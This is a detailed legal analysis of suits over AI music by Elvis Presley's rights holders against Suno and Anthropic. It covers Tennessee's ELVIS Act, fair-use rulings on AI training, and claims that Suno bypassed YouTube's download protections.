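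A successful plaintiff can recover actual losses and the defendant's profits from the use. Unlike in copyright, there is no fixed sum per violation, so Elvis Presley Enterprises would have to estimate what a licence would have cost or how much of Suno's income came from Presley's voice. A violation is also a misdemeanour punishable by up to eleven months and 29 days in jail, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, but only a prosecutor could bring that charge.

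Judges can also order a defendant to stop. Suno could try to comply by running speaker-recognition software on finished songs and blocking those with voices too similar to Presley's, though the threshold would be as hard to set as it is for matching melodies. Deleting Presley's recordings from the training data might not be enough, because the model could learn much of his sound from tribute singers. An injunction would probably have to specify how similar a voice can be to Presley's, or require reasonable measures and leave the details to Suno.

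The plaintiffs have also pleaded the common-law right recognised in *Crowell*. In *Marshall v. ESPN* (2015), a federal judge in Tennessee held that the 1984 statute had replaced that right. Rowe disagrees, and his reading is persuasive. The *Crowell* judges recognised the right three years after the statute passed and said they were not relying on the statute, and the statute's remedies are expressly additional to any others. A common-law claim would have no "primary purpose" requirement, but the right's limits are unclear, and the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that it covers imitation of a voice.

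### The closest cases

No court appears to have interpreted the ELVIS Act. *From Graceland to Capitol Hill*, an intellectual-property law firm's review of the Act's first year, reported no judicial opinions on it. The closest guidance comes from a case under New York law.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech. They had recorded scripts for small fees after hearing that the recordings were for research. Lehrman later heard a synthetic version of his voice narrating a podcast, according to Fredrikson's *Fed Court Dismisses Trademark Copyright Claims AI Voice Clones* (2025). Lovo had been selling clones of both actors' voices under invented names.

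In July 2025, ruling only on the pleadings, a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. He held that a copyright in a voice recording does not cover a clone that merely imitates it. But he allowed their claims for breach of contract and under New York's right-of-publicity and consumer-protection laws to proceed.

Presley's representatives should be encouraged that state law could protect a voice where copyright could not, but the facts of the Lovo case are less helpful to them. Lovo offered each voice clone as a separate product made from recordings of one known person, whereas Suno does not offer a product called Elvis.

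The trust that controls Johnny Cash's rights sued Coca-Cola under the ELVIS Act in Nashville in November 2025. An agency allegedly hired a tribute singer to sound as close to Cash as possible in a campaign for the college football season, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). The trust wants damages and an order to stop the advertisement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Johnny Cash Estate Sues Coca-Cola Over Soundalike Ad* (2025), an account by the trust's own lawyers. No ruling on the merits is known. Because the case involves a human singer in a commercial, a judge could decide it under the advertising rule without considering software. The ruling could still be the first to explain when a voice is "readily identifiable".

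Jason Isbell, the singer David Lowery, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Ed Calle filed a proposed class action against Suno in Massachusetts on 31 August 2026. The case relies on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states, including Tennessee, and is still at an early stage. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they describe typing only a musician's name into Suno. "Guy Forsyth" produced a song that Suno described as "blues-rock with a swampy mid-tempo shuffle". "buddy guy" produced a Chicago blues song with vocals that, they say, resemble Buddy Guy's.

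These tests are good evidence that Suno's system responds to names, but weaker evidence that it copies voices, because many of the similarities are of genre, instruments and mood. Calle plays the saxophone, so the output for his name is little help in judging whether the system copies singing. According to Music Business Worldwide, the plaintiffs accept that they don't own a style. Elvis Presley Enterprises has a narrower and probably easier case to prove, because it concerns one very famous voice and the company can play the recordings to a jury.

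The four musicians also quote Suno as saying that it does not use artists' names as a category of training metadata. If true, this supports Suno's position that its model is not meant to imitate singers. But it would not rule out imitation, because the model could still learn artists' names from lyrics.

Another group of musicians has sued Suno under Illinois law. According to the *Woulard v. Suno Complaint* (2025), the company took "voiceprints", or measurements that identify a person's voice, from the musicians' performances without following the state's biometric privacy law. That claim would not depend on whether any listener recognised the output.

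### Suno's likely defences

Suno can argue that federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, the claim. The Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and several courts have applied this to Tennessee's publicity right when a claim was really about the use of a copyrighted work. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit ruled on the same principle against the singer Debra Laws, who objected to a sample of one of her records in a Jennifer Lopez song. Her claim concerned a use of the recording that her record company had licensed.

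Midler's case came out differently because the agency had imitated her voice without using a recording. To keep their case similar to hers, the plaintiffs will want to concentrate on how Suno's songs sound. Some of their rhetoric works against this, such as the allegation that Presley's identity "was stolen and is stored on servers". The more they complain about Suno copying his records for training, the more their voice claim resembles a copyright claim, which would belong to the owner of the recordings.

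Suno also has a broader pre-emption argument, that Congress chose to let people imitate recordings and a state would defeat that choice by banning the distribution of imitations. This argument is stronger against the ELVIS Act than it was against Midler, who objected only to an imitation in a commercial. But the House committee report on the 1976 Copyright Act said that state publicity rights would survive if they protected something different in kind from copyright, such as a personal right. A court could also hold that Congress left imitation free under copyright law without giving anyone a right to use another person's identity. Suno raised pre-emption against a different Tennessee law in *Justice v. Suno*, but the plaintiffs did not answer the point and tried to replace the claim, according to Loeb & Loeb.

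#### Free speech

Songs are protected speech, and the distribution rule is unusually broad. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* notes that the Act's definition of a voice may cover human imitators such as cover bands. In *Will Tennessee's New AI Voice Law Have Unintended Consequences* (2024), Jennifer Rothman, a leading scholar of publicity rights, said the law creates "so much work for lawyers". Fishman, another expert quoted there, expected people to use the law partly to find new licensing income. Fowler and Fowler call the Act a "gold standard", but one of them is a lawyer for SAG-AFTRA, a performers' union that supported the bill.

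In publicity cases, the Ninth Circuit has looked at whether the defendant transformed the person's likeness into something new. In 2013 it ruled against the video-game company Electronic Arts, whose game showed realistic versions of college football players playing football. A synthetic Presley singing a ballad is similar, because Presley was famous for singing. New words and a new tune count in Suno's favour, though a parody would have a better claim to protection than a song that could pass for a lost Elvis single. The free-speech defence seems more likely to narrow the claim than to end it, because a judge worried about cover bands could protect them and still rule against a company that sells synthetic voices.

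#### Tennessee law in a California court

Federal courts regularly apply the law of other states, and the Ninth Circuit decides whether a celebrity's publicity right survived his death by the law of the place where he had his home when he died. That favours the Elvis plaintiffs. But there is no Tennessee decision on the Act, so the California judge will have to predict how Tennessee's highest court would read it. Suno, which is based in Massachusetts, could also object to Tennessee regulating songs that it delivers to customers in other states. If that objection succeeded, the claim would cover only songs that reached Tennessee.

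Suing in California also makes the Tennessee publicity claim more vulnerable to a defense under Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from most liability for material that other people provide. The law has an exception for intellectual property. Courts in Tennessee have assumed that the exception includes the state's publicity right, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 2007 that it includes only federal intellectual property. The plaintiffs answer that Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for material it helped to create. Suno's model produced the singing, even if a user wrote the lyrics.

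#### Who uses the voice?

Suno could say that its customers are the ones who use Presley's voice, since it makes a song only after someone enters a prompt. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs reply that Suno had already designed and sold a system that responds to musicians' names before anyone typed one. For Presley's voice, the ELVIS Act may provide a simpler reply, because its distribution rule covers anyone who "transmits" a voice or makes it available to the public, and Suno transmits every song it makes. The copyright claims are harder on this point, because the plaintiffs need to show that Suno itself did the copying. Suno's better argument is that it didn't know what the customer had asked for, and whether a jury believes that may depend on Suno's prompt logs.

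### The NO FAKES bill

Congress may replace some of this uncertainty with a national rule. On 18 June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). The bill would require online platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). A few senators raised free-speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before the full Senate votes (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*).

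The bill was awaiting that vote in July, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (Siler, 2026), and there has been no sign of its passage since. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The federal NO FAKES bill might not help much against Suno. The version introduced in 2025 covered tools "primarily designed" to produce replicas of specific people, so Suno could argue, much as it could under the ELVIS Act, that its product is a general music generator. That version would also have left older state laws on digital replicas in force, including Tennessee's. New statutes rarely apply to past conduct, so Elvis Presley Enterprises would probably still need the ELVIS Act for the songs it has already complained about.

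## Is training on songs fair use?

By early December 2026, no American court had decided whether training AI on songs is fair use. The first ruling may come in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where Judge Eumi Lee held two hearings in October about song lyrics and Claude. The case is in the same court where the Elvis plaintiffs have sued. Judges have already ruled on AI systems trained on novels and on legal summaries, but they disagree about what kind of market harm counts against fair use.

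Fair use is a defence, so Anthropic and Suno have to prove it. Judges weigh four factors together and usually care most about purpose and market harm, so the two companies don't need to win on every factor. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, a legal-search company, although two of the factors favoured the company. The law firm Klehr explains that the other two, purpose and market harm, went against Ross.

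### The four factors applied to songs

In a well-known 1994 ruling on the purpose of a use, the Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew's rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use even though the group sold it, because a parody comments on the original. In 2023 the court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation on the same question. The foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph, and photographers also license portraits to magazines, so the two uses had much the same purpose.

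Songwriters write lyrics for people to sing and hear. Anthropic copied lyrics to build a model that people mostly use for computer code, letters and answers to questions, which is a very different purpose. Suno copied songs to build a system that makes songs for people to listen to. The Warhol ruling is therefore a bigger problem for Suno than for Anthropic, even though Suno can argue that training only extracts general patterns of rhythm and harmony, and that the copies used in training aren't for listening.

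The nature of the work favours the Elvis plaintiffs in both suits because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, but courts rarely give this factor much weight.

Anthropic and Suno presumably copied whole songs, but that does not by itself rule out fair use, because judges also look at how much of the work reaches the public. In 2015 an appeals court let Google scan whole books because its search tool showed readers only snippets. A company whose model has memorised songs may find it harder to make that argument, since fifty words are about a quarter of a typical 1950s lyric but a trivial part of a novel.

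Market harm is the most disputed fair use factor. A song's owner might lose money because people get the song from the AI instead of buying it, because the AI company paid no licence fee for training, or because new AI-generated songs draw listeners away without copying any particular song. Judges agree that the first kind of loss counts but disagree about the other two.

### Two rulings on books

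In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had copied for Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections, and had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use and called it "quintessentially transformative". He also allowed the scanning, since Anthropic had paid for each printed book and destroyed it after replacing it with a digital copy.

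The judge ruled that fair use did not cover the pirated library. Anthropic had downloaded books it could have bought and kept them as a general collection, including books it might never train on. He treated this as a separate use that was not transformative. The parties settled before a trial on the pirated copies.

The authors argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works, and held that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. He also rejected their claim for lost training fees because he thought the Copyright Act gave them no right to the market for training licenses.

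*Bartz* is of limited use against the Elvis plaintiffs because the authors in that case did not allege that Claude had given any user infringing text, and Anthropic had filters to prevent it. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if such text had reached users. But he assumed, for the sake of argument, that the model had memorised the authors' books, and he still found the training fair. A judge who follows him would therefore not find training unfair solely on proof that Claude has memorised "All Shook Up".

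Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same court. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. The lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, wrote *Sandman Slim*, a novel that Cooper and colleagues found Llama had barely memorised. Meta won, but Chhabria said it won because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and produced too little evidence.

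Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative. He also agreed with Alsup that lost training fees do not count. Counting them would be circular, because any copier could have paid for a licence, so the missing fee would count against every fair use defence. The evidence showed that Llama would not produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract their text.

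Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about whether a flood of new works should count against fair use. A person who learns to write from other people's books can produce only so many of their own, but a language model can produce an almost unlimited number in very little time. If these reduce sales of the books used to train the model, Chhabria thought the harm should count and would often defeat fair use, a theory known as market dilution. Because the authors had offered no real evidence of dilution, his discussion did not affect the result, and other judges are free to ignore it.

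Dilution may be hard to prove for Presley's hits. Chhabria thought machine-made books were unlikely to draw many readers away from well-known authors, because people look for those authors by name. Similarly, a couple who want "Can't Help Falling in Love" at their wedding will not settle for a new ballad from Suno. The risk is greater when a customer wants a type of song rather than a particular one. A film director who needs thirty seconds of 1950s rock and roll for a diner scene might license a minor song from a Presley film, or might generate something suitable for almost nothing. The publishers' licensing records could show whether they have started to lose income this way.

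### An appeals court rules against Ross

The first appeals court ruling on copying for AI training came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the decision against Ross. The ruling does not bind a California judge, but it comes from a higher court than *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and both sides will have to address it.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross wanted to build a rival search engine that answered questions in plain English. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments, graded by how well they answered the question. The writers based the questions on thousands of headnotes. Ross advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

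*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The three judges held that Ross's use of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, since its search engine displayed only passages from judgments, which anyone may copy. A company can therefore lose on fair use even if its product never shows users the copied material.

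That helps the plaintiffs against Suno in particular. Suno's songs and the publishers' songs can end up on the same streaming services and compete for listeners' time. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the appeals judges at oral argument in the case seemed sceptical that a system with the same end function as the original could be fair use. Claude competes with songwriters much less directly, because most of its users want something other than a song.

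Two differences between Ross and Suno are reasons for caution. Ross's system was not generative, meaning that it created no new text, and the judges emphasized this, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross also used one company's headnotes to build a replacement for that company's product, whereas Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings and is not a replacement for the Raleigh catalogue.

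Madigan (2026), a lawyer for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning bodes badly for AI companies claiming fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the judges had done "a disservice to fair use" and had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection may be sound for one-sentence summaries of the law, but it would not help much against song lyrics, because songwriters can express the same idea in many ways.

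The same court had been friendlier to a defendant in April 2026, when it refused to stop UpCodes from publishing copyrighted technical standards and found that use transformative. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, warned that AI companies might find the precedent hard to apply to themselves. Unlike songs such as "Don't Be Cruel", the building standards had become part of the law, and people need to be able to read the law they must obey.

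### *Concord v. Anthropic*

*Concord* is the closest case to the Elvis suit against Anthropic because it concerns the same product and the same kind of work. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in Tennessee in October 2023, and the case moved to California the following year. Their songs include hits by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026).

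The publishers alleged that Claude supplied lyrics when users asked for them and sometimes when they didn't. In one example, a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". This is a stronger example than any the Elvis plaintiffs are known to have against Anthropic, because the user named neither McLean nor his song.

The publishers originally accused Anthropic of infringing directly, knowingly contributing to its users' infringement, profiting from its users' infringement that it could have prevented, and removing copyright-management information. Judge Lee revived the two claims about users in October 2025 because the amended complaint plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to create lyrics, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025).

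In spring 2026 the publishers tried to withdraw those two claims. Judge Lee paused the case for 90 days, partly to deal with the complications and to coordinate it with newer suits by the same publishers and by BMG, another music company. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, reported that the pause moved the fair use hearing from July to October. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), the hearing was once due in November 2025.

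#### The guardrails agreement

Early in the case, the publishers asked the court to bar Claude from producing their lyrics and Anthropic from training on them. The two sides settled the request about output in an agreement that Judge Lee approved in January 2025. Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails against lyrics and apply similar ones to new models. If the publishers report a failure, Anthropic must investigate, and the publishers can take an unresolved dispute to the judge.

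The agreement did not cover training. Anthropic said it would be complicated to keep current and future lyrics out of its training data because they appear all over the internet, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies (Updated)*. The RIAA, the record industry's trade group, replied that pirate services had also claimed that courts must choose between innovation and copyright, and that courts had still shut them down. In March 2025 Judge Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the publishers' lyrics. She found that the request was too vague about which songs it covered and that the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair. She left the question of fair use for later.

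The guardrails could help Anthropic's fair use defence, because *Bartz* depended partly on the absence of infringing output. They could also hurt it, because a judge may ask why Anthropic could not remove lyrics before training if it can recognise them well enough to block them in answers. Cleaning a training set is harder than checking one short answer, since lyrics also appear in fan forums, concert reviews and novels. But most copies are probably on a few hundred lyrics websites, which would be easy to leave out.

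The Elvis plaintiffs are not parties to the agreement and cannot enforce it.

#### Did Anthropic need the lyrics?

The publishers asked for summary judgment in March 2026, and Anthropic asked for it in April. PayAuthors reports that the publishers have since argued that Anthropic cannot justify copying lyrics when it says it has no particular need for them. Anthropic responds that it needed nearly all public text, which included lyrics.

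The publishers raise a real difficulty for Anthropic. If lyrics add little to Claude, Anthropic could have done without them. If they add a lot, Anthropic should arguably have paid for them. Anthropic can reply that the same reasoning would rule out training on almost any text, because a model trained on billions of documents doesn't need any particular one but couldn't be trained if all of them were removed.

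This reply is stronger for a single song than for lyrics as a category. Anthropic's engineers could settle much of the argument by training two small models, one with lyrics and one without, and comparing them on ordinary tasks and on songwriting. If they differed only in songwriting, that would help the publishers, because it would tie the copying to the one use of Claude that competes with them.

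#### The fight over diluted royalties

The publishers also rely on Chhabria's dilution theory. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group that filed a brief for Anthropic, they argue that streaming services such as Spotify divide royalties by each song's share of listening, so every play of an AI-made song reduces what other songs receive. Suppose a service has $100 million to share out and a publisher's songs get 1 percent of the plays, earning the publisher $1 million. If AI songs increase total plays by 10 percent and the money stays the same, the publisher gets about $909,000, even though people play its songs as often as before.

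The Electronic Frontier Foundation replies that copyright protects an author's expression and has never protected anyone from competition by works that don't copy it. Songs in the same style are lawful, so income lost to them does not count as harm. This argument is strong because a thousand human songwriters who uploaded new rockabilly songs would reduce the publisher's share in the same way, and the publisher could not sue any of them.

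But Anthropic made copies, whereas human songwriters did not have to copy the publisher's whole catalogue onto their own computers. Courts consider what would happen to the market if copying like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread". This test helps the publishers with an obvious weakness in their case, since removing their 499 songs from Claude's training data would hardly change the number of AI songs. The effect could be large if every developer trained on every song without paying.

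The Electronic Frontier Foundation is less convincing when it argues that other people's use of Claude to write songs is irrelevant. The courts it relies on did consider what users could do with a product. In the Google case, the judges asked whether readers could use the search snippets instead of buying the book. In its brief, the foundation also cites *Kadrey* when rejecting lost training fees, but asks Judge Lee to reject the dilution theory that decision is best known for.

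The group also argues that requiring licences would shut out small developers, while large companies could buy them from large publishers. A study it cites found that at least 64 percent of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl, which holds over 9.5 petabytes of web pages. Finding and paying every owner would be practically impossible. This is a good reason not to require a licence for every web page, but a weaker reason to exempt songs, because a few companies control many of the valuable compositions and a small developer could leave lyrics out.

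For the same reason, the dilution theory fits Claude less well than Suno. Claude writes lyrics but not music, so a user would still need a tune and a recording to release a song on Spotify. Some users may well paste Claude's lyrics into Suno, but the publishers would have to show how often that happens.

#### The October hearings

Judge Lee heard a full day of argument on 21 October 2026. She seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also said that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use, and she wondered how to "slice and dice" the case. She did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). At the second hearing, on 30 October, she was much more critical and called Anthropic's arguments "slippery".

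Judges often test both sides at a hearing, so these remarks are a poor guide to the result. They do suggest that she may treat different uses differently. She could rule that training is fair use but reciting a lyric on request is not, or leave some kinds of output to a jury. In early November she dismissed claims over more than 20,000 other songs, but that did not settle the fair use question in this case.

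A split ruling of that kind would hurt the Elvis plaintiffs as their case stands, because their evidence of Claude's output is the weakest part of their case. Their one known exchange with Claude, about remaking songs for a modern audience, might also be closer to one of the judge's "mash-ups" than to a recited lyric, although a reworded version of a single song has a weaker claim to fair use than a mixture of many songs.

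The ruling could bind Anthropic in the Elvis suit, but not the Elvis plaintiffs, who were not parties to the case and could still argue the point if Anthropic won. If Anthropic loses and the judgment becomes final, they can ask their own judge to apply a doctrine that stops a defendant from contesting an issue it has already lost. The judge could refuse, and Anthropic would argue that market harm to Presley songs is a different issue from market harm to Beyoncé songs. In practice, the ruling would strongly influence both suits, whoever wins, until the Ninth Circuit reviewed it.

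### The cases against Suno

The major record companies' lawsuit against Suno, filed in Massachusetts in June 2024, is the best-developed American case on AI music. Warner settled in November 2025 and agreed to license its music to Suno, while Universal and Sony continued the suit. As of February 2026, summary judgment motions were due by 14 August, but a pending request could have delayed the deadline by at least three months, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). No fair use ruling in the case is known.

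The record companies say that Suno copied their recordings to make music that competes with them. Suno says that it used the recordings to learn how music works, much as a young musician learns from records, and that the companies are trying to use copyright to prevent competition. The companies' claims are about sound recordings, which Congress expressly permits people to imitate. Suno can therefore also argue that competition from lawful imitations cannot be the kind of market harm that defeats fair use.

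Suno cannot use that argument in the same way against the Elvis plaintiffs, because their copyright claims are about compositions. Even if Suno beats Universal and Sony on this ground, the publishers' claims could survive.

Warner's licence may also help them, because it shows that a music company can sell training rights and that Suno can buy them. Alsup and Chhabria both dismissed lost training fees as circular, but they were considering books in 2025, when the market for such licences was young. The Delaware trial judge in the Ross case did count harm to a potential market for training data, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). A judge might give that harm more weight for music, where companies have signed licences. The argument could still be circular, because a company may buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit even if it believes it would win.

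GEMA's win in Munich went further than any American ruling on AI music. The society had sued over well-known songs such as Alphaville's "Forever Young", Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". The court found that Suno infringed by training in the United States. Since the country where copying happens generally determines which copyright law applies, the judges presumably applied American law and rejected fair use.

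A California judge is unlikely to defer to German judges on an American doctrine, especially one that American judges dispute. The facts would matter more. If the Elvis plaintiffs can repeat GEMA's test and get the original melodies back, Suno will find it harder to claim that its model learned only general patterns. The German case also concerned compositions, so it resembles the Elvis plaintiffs' case more than the record companies' case does.

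### What could change the result for the Elvis plaintiffs

The plaintiffs' best argument against Anthropic is about the ordinary market for lyrics. Websites and streaming services already pay publishers to display lyrics, so a chatbot that provides them without a licence replaces something the publishers sell. This argument avoids the circularity problem and doesn't depend on the dilution theory, but the plaintiffs need evidence that Claude actually gives people Presley lyrics. If Anthropic's logs contained thousands of such answers, its position would look much worse than it did in *Bartz*. Anthropic could argue that its use of the songs has cost the owners almost nothing if Claude had mostly refused.

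Anthropic's best argument is that Claude is a general tool that hardly anyone uses instead of an Elvis song. Internal emails could undermine this if they show that staff wanted lyrics to make Claude better at songwriting, which would contradict the account of lyrics as a by-product. Internal records could also undermine it if they show that Anthropic kept pirated songbooks in a permanent collection. Under Alsup's reasoning, that copying could be unlawful even if all the training was fair. Chhabria was less inclined to treat the pirated source as decisive, so another judge could give it less weight.

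The plaintiffs have a better case against Suno than against Anthropic, because Suno copied songs to generate new ones, which it sells to some of the same customers. Their recordings could strengthen that case if they contain long stretches of the original melodies that no user supplied. Suno's best answer is that the great majority of its output copies nobody's tune, and that copyright has never protected songwriters from new songs in the same style, a principle even the "Blurred Lines" ruling left intact.

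The plaintiffs in both suits will also need figures showing lost income. Chhabria ruled against the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* largely because they had no evidence of lost sales. The Elvis plaintiffs could compare licensing income from before and after Suno became popular, separately for the famous hits and the obscure film songs, and look for customers who used generated music instead. The hits' fame may hurt their case, because if "Can't Help Falling in Love" earns as much as ever, Suno can cite that as proof that AI songs have done no harm. The better evidence of damage may therefore come from songs that few people remember.

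## Do the claims about bypassed locks and removed credits hold up?

The Elvis plaintiffs accuse both Anthropic and Suno of bypassing technical locks and removing credits from songs. Sections 1201 and 1202 of US copyright law prohibit these acts separately from copying. According to Music Business Worldwide, each carries its own damages, up to $2,500 per act of circumvention and up to $25,000 per removal of credits. Arguing that users do the copying doesn't answer these claims, because users typing prompts didn't bypass YouTube's protections or remove credits from a training dataset.

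The stronger claim against Suno is that it bypassed locks, because Suno admits that it took audio from YouTube with a download tool. There is little public evidence that Anthropic bypassed a lock, and the claim that it removed credits is stronger.

### Would the claims survive a fair use ruling?

The circumvention claim might well survive even if a court held that training is fair use. Section 1201 makes it unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and that prohibition does not mention infringement. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff can win without showing that the bypass led to any infringement. The Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, had required such a link in 2004. The California court must follow the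 Ninth Circuit, but the judges in *MDY* left open whether fair use could be a defence to circumvention.

Suno can cite a clause in section 1201 that preserves fair use, but only as a defence "to copyright infringement", and circumvention is a separate violation. The federal appeals court in New York read the law that way in 2001. The exemption system also favours the plaintiffs. Every three years the Librarian of Congress allows certain people to bypass locks, including university researchers who want to analyse large collections of e-books and films. These people would have little need for an exemption if fair use already excused them. Still, no court is known to have applied this reasoning to an AI company that had won on fair use.

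The claim about removed credits is much more likely than the claim about bypassed locks to fail if the infringement claim fails. Section 1202 requires the plaintiffs to connect the removal to an infringement that it would help or hide. If training is lawful, it involves no infringement to hide. Judge Chhabria used this reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta* to reject the authors' claim that Meta had stripped copyright notices from their books, two days after he held that Meta's training was fair use. The Elvis plaintiffs could try to connect the removal to another infringement, such as Claude printing a protected lyric, but they would then have to show that the missing credits made a difference to it.

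### A lock on access or a lock on copying?

Section 1201 of US copyright law treats digital locks that control access to a work differently from those that only prevent copying. In a cinema, checking tickets at the door controls access, while jamming cameras inside the hall prevents copying. Section 1201 prohibits people from bypassing an access lock. For a copying lock, it prohibits making or selling tools to defeat the lock, but not using them. Congress left the user's conduct to ordinary copyright law, under which the copying may be fair use. If YouTube's protection is only a copying lock, Suno therefore did not violate section 1201 by getting past it.

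YouTube's protection, which the lawsuits call a "rolling cipher", works roughly as follows. When someone opens a video, YouTube sends the browser a small player program and the information needed to request the audio and video files, including a scrambled code. The player uses its built-in recipe to rearrange the code's characters and sends the result back, and YouTube's server delivers the files if the result is correct. YouTube changes the recipe from time to time. A stream-ripping program reads the current recipe, applies it in the same way and saves the files.

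Suno's best argument is that anyone can listen to "All Shook Up" on YouTube for free and without an account. YouTube has already given the public access, so the cipher can only be there to stop people from keeping a copy. Suno seems to have meant this when it accused the record companies of confusing "accessing" with "copying", as Bloomberg Law reported. Suno could add that a ripping program does what every browser does.

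The plaintiffs can answer with the statutory definition, under which a measure controls access if a person ordinarily has to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to get at the work. The player's calculation looks like such a process. They can also argue that YouTube lets people hear a stream but not access the file. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar distinction in 2017, when it ruled against VidAngel, which bought DVDs, decrypted them and streamed edited versions of the films. The judges held that buying a disc gives permission to watch the film but not to decrypt it. The comparison is imperfect, because a DVD's encryption scrambles the film itself, whereas the cipher scrambles only a code needed to request the file.

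#### What judges have decided so far

Judges have mostly let claims about YouTube's cipher proceed. In April 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York refused to dismiss Sony's claim against Udio, another AI music generator, although Udio argued that the cipher controls copying (Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026)). In August Judge F. Dennis Saylor in Massachusetts let Universal and Sony add the same claim to their suit against Suno. He acknowledged that deciding whether Suno broke the law would take more analysis of how the cipher and the ripping tools work (Complete Music Update (2026)).

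Two days later Saylor relied on that decision in *Justice v. Suno*, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The plaintiffs in *Justice*, independent musicians who want to represent a larger class, allege that Suno used a stream-ripping tool to get past the cipher and download their songs for training. Suno argued that they had not described an access control as the statute defines it, and Saylor disagreed. The musicians made no claim about removed credits, so the case doesn't address section 1202.

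Saylor also let their copyright claims continue, although they had not identified a Suno song that resembled one of their own. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* explains that they had about 100 outputs resembling other people's songs and comments by Suno's chief executive about what the model could do, which the judge found enough for the claims to survive a first ruling. The Elvis plaintiffs could cite this part of the decision against Anthropic, since they too lack a published example from their own catalogue, but they don't appear to have anything like 100 examples from Claude.

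None of these rulings binds a judge in California, and the judges who made them had to accept the plaintiffs' description of the cipher as true. The Munich court that ruled for GEMA went further and found that Suno had obtained training data illegally, including by stream-ripping, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A judge in California will probably want evidence from YouTube's engineers before deciding.

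### Suno's admission about YouTube

Suno has largely conceded the facts. On 20 October 2026 it answered a second suit by the record companies, over 60,202 more recordings. It admitted taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free download program, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). It denied that this was unlawful and disputed the companies' account of what YouTube meant its technology to do. The Elvis plaintiffs sued 17 days later. They reportedly accuse Suno of evading copyright protection measures, and the admission should make it much easier for them to prove that it used a ripping tool.

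They still have to connect the tool to their songs. Suno source code that a hacker obtained, which the news site 404 Media reported on in July, may help. In its own suit against Suno, Round Hill cites a dataset in that code labelled "youtube_music", with more than two million clips and 113,879 hours of audio, according to Music Business Worldwide. That is about 3.4 minutes per clip, the length of an ordinary pop song, so Suno was probably saving whole songs, though the figures do not show which ones.

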